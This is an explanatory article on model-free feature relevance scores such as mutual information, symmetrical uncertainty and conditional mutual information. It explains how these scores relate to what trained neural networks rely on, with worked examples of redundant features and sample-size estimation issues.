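# Model-free feature relevance scores as baselines for what neural networks rely on, and how redundant features mislead them

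## What does it mean for a feature to be relevant, and for a network to rely on it?

A neural network classifier takes a list of input values, called features, and predicts a label, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its predictions fit a set of labelled examples. The trained weights do not directly show which features matter. An analyst can investigate this by studying the network or by measuring how much information each feature carries about the label in the examples. The second method does not require training a network.

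A model-free relevance score is computed from features and labels alone. The best known is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the label that comes from knowing the feature. Symmetrical uncertainty rescales mutual information to lie between 0 and 1, and conditional mutual information measures what a feature adds when other features are already known. These scores take little computation and require no access to the network. A high score can be reasonable evidence that a network trained on the same data uses the feature. This inference fails most clearly when features are redundant, meaning that more than one of them supplies the same information about the label, because the network can then use one and ignore the others.

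Suppose the label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Feature A agrees with Y 90% of the time, whichever value Y has. Feature B is an exact copy of A. Feature C agrees with Y 80% of the time, independently of A given Y. Someone who sees only A should guess that Y equals A, and will be wrong 10% of the time. Seeing B as well changes nothing. Seeing C as well as A changes how confident they should be, but never the guess. When A is 1, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.90 without C, about 0.97 if C is also 1, and about 0.69 if C is 0.

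### What the data contain

A feature can be "relevant" in several senses, even when no network is involved. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) classifies these senses by the condition under which a feature counts as irrelevant.

| Sense of "irrelevant" | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Taken alone, the feature is independent of the label | True of none of the three |
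| Conditional | The feature is independent of the label given all the other features | True of A and of B, false of C |
| Risk-based | The best model in some class does equally well without the feature | True of A and of B; true of C if the loss only counts wrong guesses, false if it also grades the stated probabilities |
| Causal | Setting the feature from outside leaves the distribution of the label unchanged | The percentages leave this open: A could be a cause of Y or a symptom |
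| Functional | A given prediction function returns the same output whatever value the feature takes | Depends on the network |

Only the functional sense concerns one particular trained network, and it involves no data distribution. Mutual information measures relevance in the marginal sense, and conditional mutual information measures it in the conditional sense. Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of these senses coincide under substantial assumptions, one of which is violated when features are redundant.

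A feature's relevance depends on the dataset it is measured on, but a trained network can keep relying on a feature in data where it is irrelevant. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, and on half of each in another. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random dog above a random cat. Networks trained on the uneven set scored 0.92 on test images with the same uneven watermarks, but only 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the balanced set scored 0.89 on both. The presence of a watermark gives no information about the animal in the balanced test images, so a relevance score computed there would be zero,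 yet the networks trained on the uneven set still used it.

Relevance and reliance are easy to confuse in practice. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes applied work that treats statements about how features affect a model's prediction as statements about how they relate to the real outcome, usually without comment. This is understandable because, as *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) argues, analysts often care about the process that generated the data and have little interest in the model's mechanics for their own sake. But someone auditing a deployed network wants to know what the network relies on, and facts about the data are at best indirect evidence of that.

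### Reliance as the result of an experiment

To find out whether a network relies on a feature, change the feature and watch the network. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn this into a definition. Fix a model $f$ and a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each prediction. Let $e_{\text{orig}}(f)$ be the expected loss on ordinary examples. Then draw pairs of independent examples, keep the label and all other features from one, and take the feature of interest from the other. The expected loss on these hybrids is $e_{\text{switch}}(f)$. The switch leaves the feature's own distribution as it was but destroys its connection to the label and to the other features. Model reliance is the ratio

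$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}.$$

A value of 1 means scrambling the feature leaves the loss unchanged, and a value of 2 means the loss doubles. Values below 1 can occur, for instance when a model treats a feature as positively related to the label although the relation is negative, but a better model is usually available in such cases.

Suppose a network in the A, B, C example has learned to output A, and let the loss be the share of wrong guesses. Its ordinary loss is 0.1. When A is scrambled, its guesses are no better than coin flips and its loss rises to 0.5, so its reliance on A is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Scrambling B doesn't change the loss, so its reliance on B is 1, even though B matches A in every example.

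In a finite dataset, Fisher and colleagues estimate the switched loss by averaging over all mismatched pairs of examples or, with less computation, by splitting the data in half and swapping the feature's values between the halves. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, is similar but shuffles the feature's column once at random. Reliance can also be defined as a difference, $e_{\text{switch}}(f) - e_{\text{orig}}(f)$, which is 0.4 for the network that outputs A. The difference is more practical when a network makes almost no mistakes, because the ratio then has a denominator close to zero.

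Whether a network relies on a feature can depend on what the analyst measures, so any claim about reliance has to name the measured quantity. Suppose another network reads A and C and outputs the exact probability that Y is 1. Scrambling C moves the output between, say, 0.97 and 0.69, but the output stays on the same side of 0.5, so the number of wrong guesses doesn't change. The network therefore relies on C when reliance is measured by its outputs or by a loss that scores probabilities, but not when it is measured by accuracy.

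A claim about reliance also has to name the intervention. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on an R package for feature importance, points out that loss-based measures quantify reliance under a particular scheme, such as permutation or refitting, and so are not interchangeable with measures of statistical dependence. Refitting is the scheme most likely to mislead here. In leave-one-out retraining, an analyst deletes a feature, trains again, and compares the losses of the two models. Fisher and colleagues call the result algorithm reliance, because it compares two models instead of describing either one. If the analyst deletes A in the example, the new network will learn to output B, with the same loss of 0.1. Retraining thus suggests that A is dispensable. That is true of the learning problem, but not of the original network, which used only A.

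Shuffling A while leaving B unchanged also creates a problem, because it produces inputs in which the two disagree, and no such inputs occur in the data. The network's behavior on these inputs is a real property of the network, but training never corrected it.

### Where the scores came from

Relevance scores are much older than the practice of explaining neural networks. In the early 1990s, machine learning researchers wanted to discard useless inputs before training, both to improve accuracy and to reduce computation. Methods that do this by ranking or dropping features using only the data are called filters. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) reviews two early ones. FOCUS, from 1991, searches for the smallest set of features that determines the label. Relief, from 1992, samples examples and compares each with its nearest neighbour of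 the same class and its nearest neighbour of the other class, giving weight to features that differ across classes. Unlike Relief, FOCUS tries to remove duplicate features, but it can choose badly. Given patient records that include a social security number, it will select that number alone, because it identifies every patient and hence every diagnosis.

Battiti (1994), in *Using Mutual Information for Selecting Features in Supervised Neural Net Learning*, brought the idea to neural networks. He scored each candidate input by its mutual information with the class before learning starts, and described the scores as a "useful diagnosis" of which features are relevant and how they depend on each other. His selection procedure penalizes candidates that overlap with features already selected. In the example, with the penalties he recommends, it would select A or B first and then C, passing over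 the copy. Battiti also noted that a classifier can remain uncertain because its inputs lack the information or because the network "wastes" information it has, for example through poor training, and that the scores bear only on the first cause.

John and colleagues took the objection further, arguing that a filter ignores the learning algorithm that will use the features. They proposed wrappers, which score a set of features by the accuracy the algorithm achieves with it. One of their test cases has a label that four features determine exactly, plus a fifth feature that matches the label 75% of the time and a sixth that is pure noise. Standard decision-tree learners put the 75% feature at the root of the tree and do worse than they would without it. A wrapper that started with all the features and removed them step by step cut the error from 18.8% to zero. These figures come from decision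 trees on a tiny artificial problem and do not carry over to modern networks, but the case shows that which features a learner uses depends on how it searches as well as on the data.

The same paper calls a feature strongly relevant if removing it from the full set changes the probabilities of the label. A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adds information about the label to some smaller set. In the example, C is strongly relevant and A and B are only weakly relevant, even though either A or B alone predicts Y better than C does. By 2003 the field was also selecting features to understand the process behind the data. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) lists this aim alongside making predictors better and faster.

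### Methods that start from the network

An attribution method assigns each feature a share of a trained model's output or performance. Gradient methods, often called saliency maps, compute how fast the output changes as a feature changes slightly. Integrated gradients add up those rates along a path from a reference input, such as all zeros, to the actual input, so that the shares sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs. Permutation methods shuffle a feature across examples. Ablation methods replace the feature with a fixed value, or remove it and retrain the model.

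Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Computing it requires a rule for filling in the features that have not yet been added. Marginal Shapley values fill them in without regard to the features already present, while conditional Shapley values take into account the correlations between the two groups. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that 26 existing methods, including permutation and Shapley methods, amount to different ways of simulating the removal of a feature.

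An attribution method that has access to the network may still not measure what the network relies on. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index credit, because it correlates with features the model does use. Marginal Shapley values gave it none. Chen and colleagues defend both methods for different purposes. Marginal values suit a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know what the bank's model responds to, while conditional values suit a biologist looking for genes worth testing, who may prefer to spread credit over every gene that carries the signal. So an attribution method can measure something close to what a relevance score measures, and two methods can disagree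 without either having failed.

### Three uses for a model-free baseline

The oldest use of these scores, and the one Battiti had in mind, is as a first guess at what a network relies on. When the network does not exist yet, or its owner will not share it, the data may be all we have. For A, B and C, the guess would be that a network relies on A and B equally and on C less. For the network that outputs A, this guess is right about A and C but wrong about B.

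A relevance score can also serve as a minimum standard for attribution methods, which need one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method makes assumptions, and cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*, built datasets in which a known rule over a few features sets the label, added up to two thousand random features, and ran filters alongside the attribution methods. If a filter finds the features in the rule and an attribution method with full access to a trained network does not, that failure needs an explanation. The network may not have learned one of those features, in which case an attribution method that correctly reports this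 will score worse. The comparison is therefore fair only where there is separate evidence that the network learned the rule.

Clark and colleagues used cruder baselines for images, comparing attribution maps with the output of an edge-detection filter and with the raw picture. Neither baseline depends on the labels, so they aren't relevance scores, but the reasoning is similar. A map that closely resembles the output of an edge detector is weak evidence about what a network has learned.

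The remaining use is to learn from cases where relevance and reliance disagree. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) recommends studying the process behind the data before the black box, since this can expose disparities between the two. If a feature has high relevance but low reliance, the network may have failed to use it, or may get the same information from somewhere else. If a feature has low relevance but high reliance, the network may be combining features that are informative only together, or using a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps to cancel noise in another. It may also have learned a shortcut from training data unlike the data at hand, as the watermark networks did. The mismatch alone does not show which of these has happened. For example, B's score suggests that the network that outputs A failed to use useful information,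 and we have to know that B is a copy of A to see that the network missed nothing.

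## How are mutual information, symmetrical uncertainty and conditional mutual information computed?

Mutual information, symmetrical uncertainty and conditional mutual information all start from entropy, which measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it. If a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.469 bits, because its tosses are mostly predictable, and a coin with two heads has none. A variable with $k$ possible values has the most entropy, $\log_2 k$ bits, when all of them are equally likely, so a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits. Some authors use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

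### Mutual information

Conditional entropy, $H(Y|X)$, is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after someone learns $X$, averaged over the values of $X$. Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and after:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X).$$

In the running example, the label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Feature A agrees with Y 90% of the time. Whichever value A takes, the remaining uncertainty about Y is the same as for the 90% coin, so $H(Y|A)$ is 0.469 bits. The mutual information between A and Y is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Feature C agrees with Y 80% of the time. The entropy of an 80% coin is 0.722 bits, so the mutual information between C and Y is 0.278 bits.

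These scores aren't proportional to accuracy. A's accuracy is 40 percentage points above chance and C's is 30, but A's score is nearly twice C's. A feature that agreed with Y 70% of the time would score 0.119.

There is an equivalent formula, which Mielniczuk (2022), in *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection*, takes as the definition. It compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often the pair would occur if the feature and the label were independent:

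$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

A and Y are both 1 in 45% of examples, compared with 25% if they were independent. Each example where they agree contributes $\log_2(0.45/0.25)$, or 0.848 bits, and each example where they disagree contributes $\log_2(0.05/0.25)$, or −2.322 bits. Averaging the two with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.531 again. Swapping $X$ and $Y$ in this version changes nothing, so mutual information is symmetric. It is also zero only when the two variables are independent, whereas linear correlation can be zero even for a feature that determines the label through a curved relationship.

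### Conditional mutual information

Conditional mutual information is the same kind of difference, except that someone already knows another variable $Z$ at the start:

$$I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) - H(Y|X,Z).$$

$Z$ can be one feature or a whole set of them.

To compute it for A and C, we need the uncertainty that remains when someone sees both. There are only two cases to consider. A and C agree with each other in 74% of examples, and Y then matches both of them with probability 0.973, which leaves 0.179 bits. In the other 26%, Y matches A with probability 0.692, which leaves 0.890 bits. The average, $H(Y|A,C)$, is 0.74 × 0.179 + 0.26 × 0.890 = 0.364. Hence

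$$I(C;Y|A) = 0.469 - 0.364 = 0.105, \qquad I(A;Y|C) = 0.722 - 0.364 = 0.358.$$

The chain rule provides a check on these values. The information two features give together equals the information from one plus what the other adds once the first is known, in either order. Starting with A gives 0.531 + 0.105 = 0.636, and starting with C gives 0.278 + 0.358 = 0.636. Both match the direct calculation, 1 − 0.364 = 0.636.

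| Feature | Information about Y alone (bits) | Information about Y given the other feature (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.531 | 0.358 |
| C | 0.278 | 0.105 |

Both features lose 0.173 bits when the other is known, although their errors are independent. The reason is that each predicts Y and so each partly predicts the other. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, split conditional information into three terms that show this:

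$$I(C;Y|A) = I(C;Y) - I(C;A) + I(C;A|Y).$$

The first term is C's own relevance. The second is its overlap with A, here 0.173 bits. The third is whatever association between A and C remains among examples with the same label, which is zero here by construction. So C's conditional score is 0.278 − 0.173 + 0 = 0.105. (If the known feature were B, the exact copy of A, A's conditional score would fall all the way to zero.)

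C's 0.105 bits come entirely from changes in confidence, because seeing C as well as A never changes the best guess about Y.

The third term can also make a feature's conditional score larger than its score alone. For example, suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair bits and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same. Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever value $X_1$ has, so $I(X_1;Y)$ is zero. But someone who already knows $X_2$ can work out Y exactly from $X_1$, so $I(X_1;Y|X_2)$ is 1 bit. In Brown and colleagues' decomposition, the first two terms are zero and the third is 1 bit, because among examples with the same label either bit determines the other.

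Mielniczuk calls the change from $I(X;Y)$ to $I(X;Y|Z)$ the interaction information. It is −0.173 for A and C and +1 for exclusive-or. A negative value indicates redundancy and a positive one synergy. The two can offset each other, so a pair of features can show both and still have a value near zero.

*MINERVA* (Muvunza, Kraev et al., 2025) describes a similar pattern in financial fraud. Two transactions from different users that share a device identifier may indicate that someone has taken over an account, so the signal is whether two values are equal. If the values are independent and spread evenly, neither one alone gives any information about whether they are equal, and a filter that scores features one at a time will miss both. Conditioning on one other feature is enough to reveal an interaction between two features, but not one among three. For example, if Y records whether the sum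 of three fair bits is odd, each bit scores zero alone or given one other bit, and scores a full bit only when both of the others are known.

### Symmetrical uncertainty

Mutual information tends to favour features with many values. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rows, half of them with label 1, and one column is a unique identifier such as a customer number. Each number occurs only once, so the identifier determines the label perfectly within this dataset. Its mutual information, computed from the observed frequencies, is therefore 1 bit, nearly double A's score. Yet it would be useless for predicting a new customer's label. The social security number that misled the FOCUS algorithm is such an identifier.

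Symmetrical uncertainty reduces such scores by dividing by the entropies of both variables:

$$SU(X,Y) = \frac{2\,I(X;Y)}{H(X)+H(Y)}.$$

*Feature Selection for High-Dimensional Data* (Yu and Liu, 2003) uses symmetrical uncertainty, with a formula taken from a 1988 textbook, because it compensates for mutual information's bias toward features with many values and puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means the variables are independent, and a score of 1 means each completely predicts the other. Calculating the score for one feature takes time proportional to the number of rows, so scoring thousands of features takes little compute.

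Rescaling doesn't change the scores of A and C. Both features, like Y, are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so all the entropies are 1 bit and the formula reduces to $2I/2 = I$. This gives symmetrical uncertainties of 0.531 for A and 0.278 for C. The identifier has an entropy of $\log_2 1000$, about 9.97 bits, so its score falls to 2 × 1 / (9.97 + 1), or about 0.18, and it now ranks below both A and C.

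But 0.18 is still far too high for a column with no predictive value. A binary feature that really does agree with the label 70% of the time scores only 0.119. The division also lowers the scores of good features with many values. A feature with eight equally likely values that determines a balanced label exactly, in new data as well as old, has a symmetrical uncertainty of 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5, which is less than A's 0.531 even though A is wrong one time in ten. Symmetrical uncertainty therefore works best for comparing features with similar numbers of values.

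Symmetrical uncertainty, like mutual information, scores each bit in the exclusive-or example at zero. *Understanding a Version of Multivariate Symmetric Uncertainty to assist in Feature Selection* (2017) examines an extension that scores several variables jointly to detect such interactions. Sosa Cabrera (2024), in *Representatividad Muestral en la Incertidumbre Simétrica Multivariada para la Selección de Atributos*, simulated mixtures of informative and uninformative features and found that the joint score is again affected by the number of values each feature has, as well as by the number of features and the sample size. He proposes a rule of thumb for choosing combinations of the three that keep the score reliable.

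### Estimating the scores from a sample

The calculations for A and C used known probabilities. In practice, an analyst has to estimate them from a table of data, usually as the share of rows in which each value or combination of values occurs. This is called the plug-in estimate.

Plug-in estimates of mutual information are too high on average when the feature is pure noise. Even if a feature and a label are independent, their counts in a finite sample will almost never match independence exactly, and the formula counts any mismatch as information. Because the estimate can't go below zero, there are no negative errors to cancel the positive ones. The usual large-sample approximation, which Mielniczuk reviews, gives the size of the effect. For a feature with $I$ values and a label with $J$ values, both independent, $2n$ times the estimate in nats follows a chi-squared distribution with $(I-1)(J-1)$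 degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of rows. A chi-squared variable's mean equals its degrees of freedom, so a noise feature scores on average about

$$\frac{(I-1)(J-1)}{2n}\ \text{nats}.$$

With 100 rows and a binary label, a binary noise feature scores about 0.007 bits on average, which is negligible for most purposes. Brown and colleagues suggest that around 100 rows should be plenty for two binary variables. A noise feature with ten values scores about 0.065 bits on the same 100 rows, as much as the true score of a binary feature that agrees with the label 65% of the time. The identifier is an extreme case of the same problem, but the formula does not apply to it because the formula assumes many rows for every combination of values.

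When a feature is informative, random error matters more than bias. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. For A it is about 0.095 bits with 100 rows and 0.03 with 1,000, and C's errors are slightly smaller. So 100 rows would usually be enough to rank A correctly above C, but not to reliably separate two features whose scores differ by 0.05.

#### Continuous features

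Plug-in estimates need values that repeat, but a continuous measurement such as income may never take the same value twice. The simplest remedy is binning, which replaces each value with the interval it falls in. The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of rows. One rule of thumb is to use as many bins as the cube root of the number of rows, or ten bins for 1,000 rows.

The choice of bins can determine the score. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 exactly when the feature lies between 0.25 and 0.75. With two equal bins, each bin contains as many 1s as 0s, and the estimated information is zero however large the sample. With four bins it is 1 bit, the correct answer. Using more bins leaves the information at 1 bit but raises the entropy of the binned feature, so its symmetrical uncertainty falls from 0.67 with four bins to 0.5 with eight and 0.4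 with sixteen, and approaches zero as the bins get narrower. Symmetrical uncertainties of continuous features are therefore comparable only if the analyst bins all the features the same way.

Experiments haven't found a binning method that is best in general. Browne, Manna and Prestwich (2016), in *Relevance-Redundancy Dominance*, tried seven binning methods on four credit datasets, with twelve relevance statistics and three classifiers. The most accurate classifier used a different binning method on each dataset, but the differences were modest. On the Australian dataset, the best and worst results they report are 86.3% and 84.5%, and each varied by 2 to 2.5 percentage points across random splits. These two results also come from different relevance statistics, so the gap isn't due to binning alone.

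Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, plot each of $N$ examples as a point, with $x$ on one axis and $y$ on the other. Around each point they find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their gaps in $x$ and in $y$. They then count how many points lie closer than that distance in $x$ alone, $n_x$, and how many in $y$ alone, $n_y$. The estimate in nats is

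$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_y+1)\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote the average over all points and $\psi$, the digamma function, is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

If $x$ and $y$ are unrelated, points that are close in $x$ are scattered in $y$, so the $k$ nearest neighbours in both variables together are far away and both counts are large. With 1,000 points and $k = 4$, counts of about 59 each give an estimate of roughly zero. If $x$ and $y$ are closely related, the neighbours are nearby and the counts are small. Counts of 19 each would give about 2.2 nats, or 3.2 bits.

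Kraskov and colleagues tested their method on normally distributed variables, whose true mutual information is a simple function of their correlation, and on several other distributions. For independent variables, individual estimates scattered around zero, but their average was indistinguishable from zero at every sample size tried, unlike that of the plug-in estimate. They conjecture that this always holds, but say they have no proof. The user must also choose $k$. *Evaluation of mutual information estimators on nonlinear dynamic systems* (2008) points out that a large $k$ acts much like a small number of bins, smoothing over fine structure. The original formula assumes that both variables are continuous, but a classification label is discrete. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) addresses that case.

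Muvunza and colleagues instead train a neural network to distinguish real pairs of features and labels from shuffled ones. The network's performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Because the network can take all the features as input at once, the estimate can include information that two features provide only in combination. The method is model-free only in a looser sense, since it requires a trained model, though not the one whose reliance on the features is being studied.

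#### Conditional scores need far more data

To estimate $I(X;Y|Z)$ by counting, an analyst groups the rows by their value of $Z$, estimates the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ within each group, and averages the estimates. Adding a binary feature to $Z$ doubles the number of groups, so keeping the groups the same size requires twice as many rows. Adding a feature with ten bins requires ten times as many.

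Mielniczuk gives the example of ten binary conditioning features and 1,000 rows. There are 1,024 possible groups, so the average group has about one row. If the features are independent fair bits, about 38% of rows will be alone in their group. A single row has only one value of $X$ and one of $Y$, so it contributes zero information however strongly the two are related. Another 37% will be in groups of two. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated fair bits, both will differ between the two rows in a quarter of these groups, and each of those groups will look like a perfect relationship worth 1 bit. The estimate can therefore leave out real information and include false information in the same dataset.

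Missed information seems to be the more common problem in practice, at least when a filter uses a significance test to decide whether to keep adding features. Mielniczuk describes a comparison on two benchmark datasets in which the full conditional score stopped detecting informative features very early because there were too few rows per group. Many filters therefore condition on one selected feature at a time and combine the results. With 1,000 rows and a binary conditioning feature, this leaves about 500 rows in each group. However, these filters can't detect interactions among three or more features, such as the one in the odd-sum example.

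#### Telling a score from noise

Because noise features get positive scores, an analyst needs to know what score to expect from a feature with no information. The analyst can estimate this by shuffling the label column, which destroys any connection with the features but keeps the number of rows, the number of values and the balance of the label. The analyst recomputes the score after each of $M$ shuffles. If $m$ of these scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is $(m+1)/(M+1)$. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

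This test shows that the identifier scores no better than chance. However the labels are shuffled, each customer number still has exactly one label beside it, so every shuffled score is 1 bit, the same as the real score, and the p-value is 1. The p-value is also 1 for symmetrical uncertainty, because the real and shuffled scores are all 0.18. Subtracting the average shuffled score from the real one makes the identifier's score exactly zero, which dividing by entropies could not do. For A with 1,000 rows, shuffled scores average 0.0007 bits and only about one in twenty exceeds 0.003, so the real score of 0.531 is clearly not due to chance.

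For conditional scores, the values of $X$ are shuffled within each group of rows that share the same $Z$. This removes any information $X$ adds but preserves the relationships of $Z$ with both $X$ and $Y$. Shuffling the labels across the whole dataset would test the wrong hypothesis, because it would also break their connection with $Z$. If $Z$ is continuous, there may be no two rows with the same value, and one solution is to replace each $X$ with the $X$ from a row with a similar $Z$.

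That solution is only approximate, and some approximation is unavoidable. Mielniczuk cites a proof that a test of conditional independence that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every continuous distribution will detect any given real dependence at most 5% of the time. Useful tests therefore have to assume something about the data, for instance that the label's distribution changes smoothly with $Z$.

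A low p-value also doesn't mean that a score is large. With a million rows, a feature that matches a balanced label 50.5% of the time will usually pass the test, although its score is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Testing more features also means that more will pass by chance. Gene expression datasets often have over 10,000 features, and if none of them carried any information about the label, about 500 would still have p-values below 0.05.

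## When should a score computed from data match what a network relies on?

A relevance score describes the data and reliance describes a network, so any match between them has to come from training. Training lowers a network's loss, and using informative features usually helps. The match can be exact for a network that predicts as well as the data allow. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proves that the performance such a network gains from a set of features equals the mutual information between those features and the label. The proof requires a particular loss and way of removing features.

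### What an optimal network gains from its features

The loss is log loss, also called cross-entropy, which most classification networks minimize in training. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is 1 bit when that probability is 1/2 and zero when it is 1. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each label given all the features, has the lowest possible expected log loss.

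To measure how well a network $f$ does with only a set $S$ of its features, Covert and colleagues average its output over the missing features. They draw the missing values from their distribution given the features that are present:

$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

In the running example with only features A and C, the Bayes-optimal classifier gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.973 when A and C are both 1, and 0.692 when A is 1 and C is 0. C is 1 in 74% of the examples in which A is 1. Removing C by averaging over its values gives 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.692 = 0.900, which is exactly the probability that Y is 1 given A = 1 alone.

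The same thing happens with any set of features. Averaging the Bayes-optimal output in this way gives $p(y|x_S)$, the best prediction anyone could make from $S$, and the expected log loss of that prediction is the conditional entropy $H(Y|X_S)$. With no features at all, the output is just the overall frequency of each label, and the loss is $H(Y)$. The gain from $S$ is the difference:

$$v(S) = H(Y) - H(Y|X_S) = I(X_S;Y).$$

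An analyst can measure the left side by experimenting on the network and can compute the right side without a network. A new optimal classifier trained on $S$ alone would also have a loss of $H(Y|X_S)$. So for an optimal network, removing a feature gives the same answer as retraining without it, though the two can differ for an ordinary network.

### Dividing the gain among single features

The equation covers sets of features, and there are several ways to get from it to a score for one feature. If the analyst starts with no features and adds one, the gain is its mutual information with the label. If the analyst starts with all the features and removes one, the loss is its conditional mutual information given the rest. A compromise is the feature's Shapley value, which averages its gain over every order of adding the features. Covert and colleagues call this the SAGE value, for Shapley additive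 global importance. For an optimal network with $d$ features, it equals

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} I(X_i;Y|X_S).$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ that does not contain feature $i$. The weights for each set size add up to the same total. A and C can be ordered in only two ways, so each SAGE value is the average of two numbers.

| Feature | Gain when added first (bits) | Gain when added last (bits) | SAGE value (bits) |
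|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.531 | 0.358 | 0.444 |
| C | 0.278 | 0.105 | 0.191 |
| Sum | 0.809 | 0.463 | 0.636 |

Only the SAGE values add up to the 0.636 bits that A and C provide together (allowing for rounding). Scoring each feature as if it were added first counts their overlap twice, and scoring each as if it were added last leaves the overlap out.

A score can therefore fail to match an experiment because the two belong to different columns. Symmetrical uncertainty belongs in the first column because it rescales a feature's mutual information. Permutation importance disturbs one feature and leaves the others in place, so conditional mutual information is the more natural score to compare it with.

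We can also use conditional information to show that a network short of the optimum relies on a feature. A network that ignores C cannot have an expected log loss below 0.469 bits, the uncertainty that remains given A. The best possible loss with both features is 0.364 bits. If a network's loss on new data is reliably 0.42 bits, we can conclude without inspecting it that it uses C. In general, a network must use a feature if its loss exceeds the optimum by less than that feature's conditional information.

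The reverse case is a feature with no conditional information. The true probabilities don't depend on it once the other features are known, so an optimal network doesn't need it. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) require that a feature's importance be zero if and only if it is independent of the label given all the other features. They argue that training filters out such features, so even ordinary permutation importance should score them near zero. But they assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, which excludes copies such as B.

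### When the conditions fail

Real networks are not optimal. The expected log loss of any network is $H(Y|X)$ plus a penalty for outputting the wrong probabilities, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same holds after removing features. If the network's average output matches the label frequencies, its gain from $S$ is

$$v_f(S) = I(X_S;Y) - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Y|X_S)\,\|\,f_S(Y|X_S)\big)\right].$$

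The information is then an upper limit on the gain. An undertrained network that hasn't learned to use C and gives a probability of 0.9 to the label A indicates has a loss of 0.469 bits. This is 0.105 bits above the optimum, which equals C's conditional information.

Overfitting can make a score computed from data differ from what a network relies on, even when the network uses the right feature. Suppose a network also follows A but has become overconfident, giving a probability of 0.999 to the label A indicates. Its accuracy is still 90%, and scrambling A would still reduce that to 50%. Yet its log loss is 0.998 bits, so its gain from A is only 0.002 bits, compared with the 0.531 bits of information A provides about the label. A network can also memorize accidental patterns in a noise feature, and removing that feature would then improve its predictions on new data. The feature's contribution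 is therefore negative, which is impossible for an optimal network because conditional information is never negative.

A change in the data can have a similar effect. Covert and colleagues trained a model on a Portuguese bank's marketing data, then tested it on data with the month code shifted by one. The SAGE value for month fell well below its value on correctly coded data. A relevance score would not reveal this error, because relabelling the months consistently doesn't change their mutual information with the outcome.

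The choice of loss matters too. With squared error, the gain of an optimal model is the share of the label's variance that the features explain, rather than their mutual information with the label. The difference is small in the running example, where A gets 70% of the total gain and C gets 30% under either loss. If the analyst counts only wrong guesses, A gets 62.5% and C gets 37.5%, and removing C from the full set doesn't increase the number of wrong guesses.

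Analysts probably most often break the condition about filling in missing features, because estimating the distribution of some features given others takes a lot of data. In their experiments, Covert and colleagues drew the missing values independently of the features present, as in marginal Shapley values. For the optimal network on A and C, drawing them this way changes the SAGE values from 0.444 and 0.191 to 0.475 and 0.161. They still sum to 0.636, but they no longer equal averages of mutual information.

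Shuffling C, as permutation importance does, raises the optimal network's loss by 0.238 bits, more than twice C's conditional information. Averaging the network's outputs over the possible values of C makes its predictions less confident, while shuffling C leaves them confident but sometimes wrong. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, with squared error, replacing a feature with random draws from its conditional distribution raises the loss exactly twice as much as averaging over those draws.

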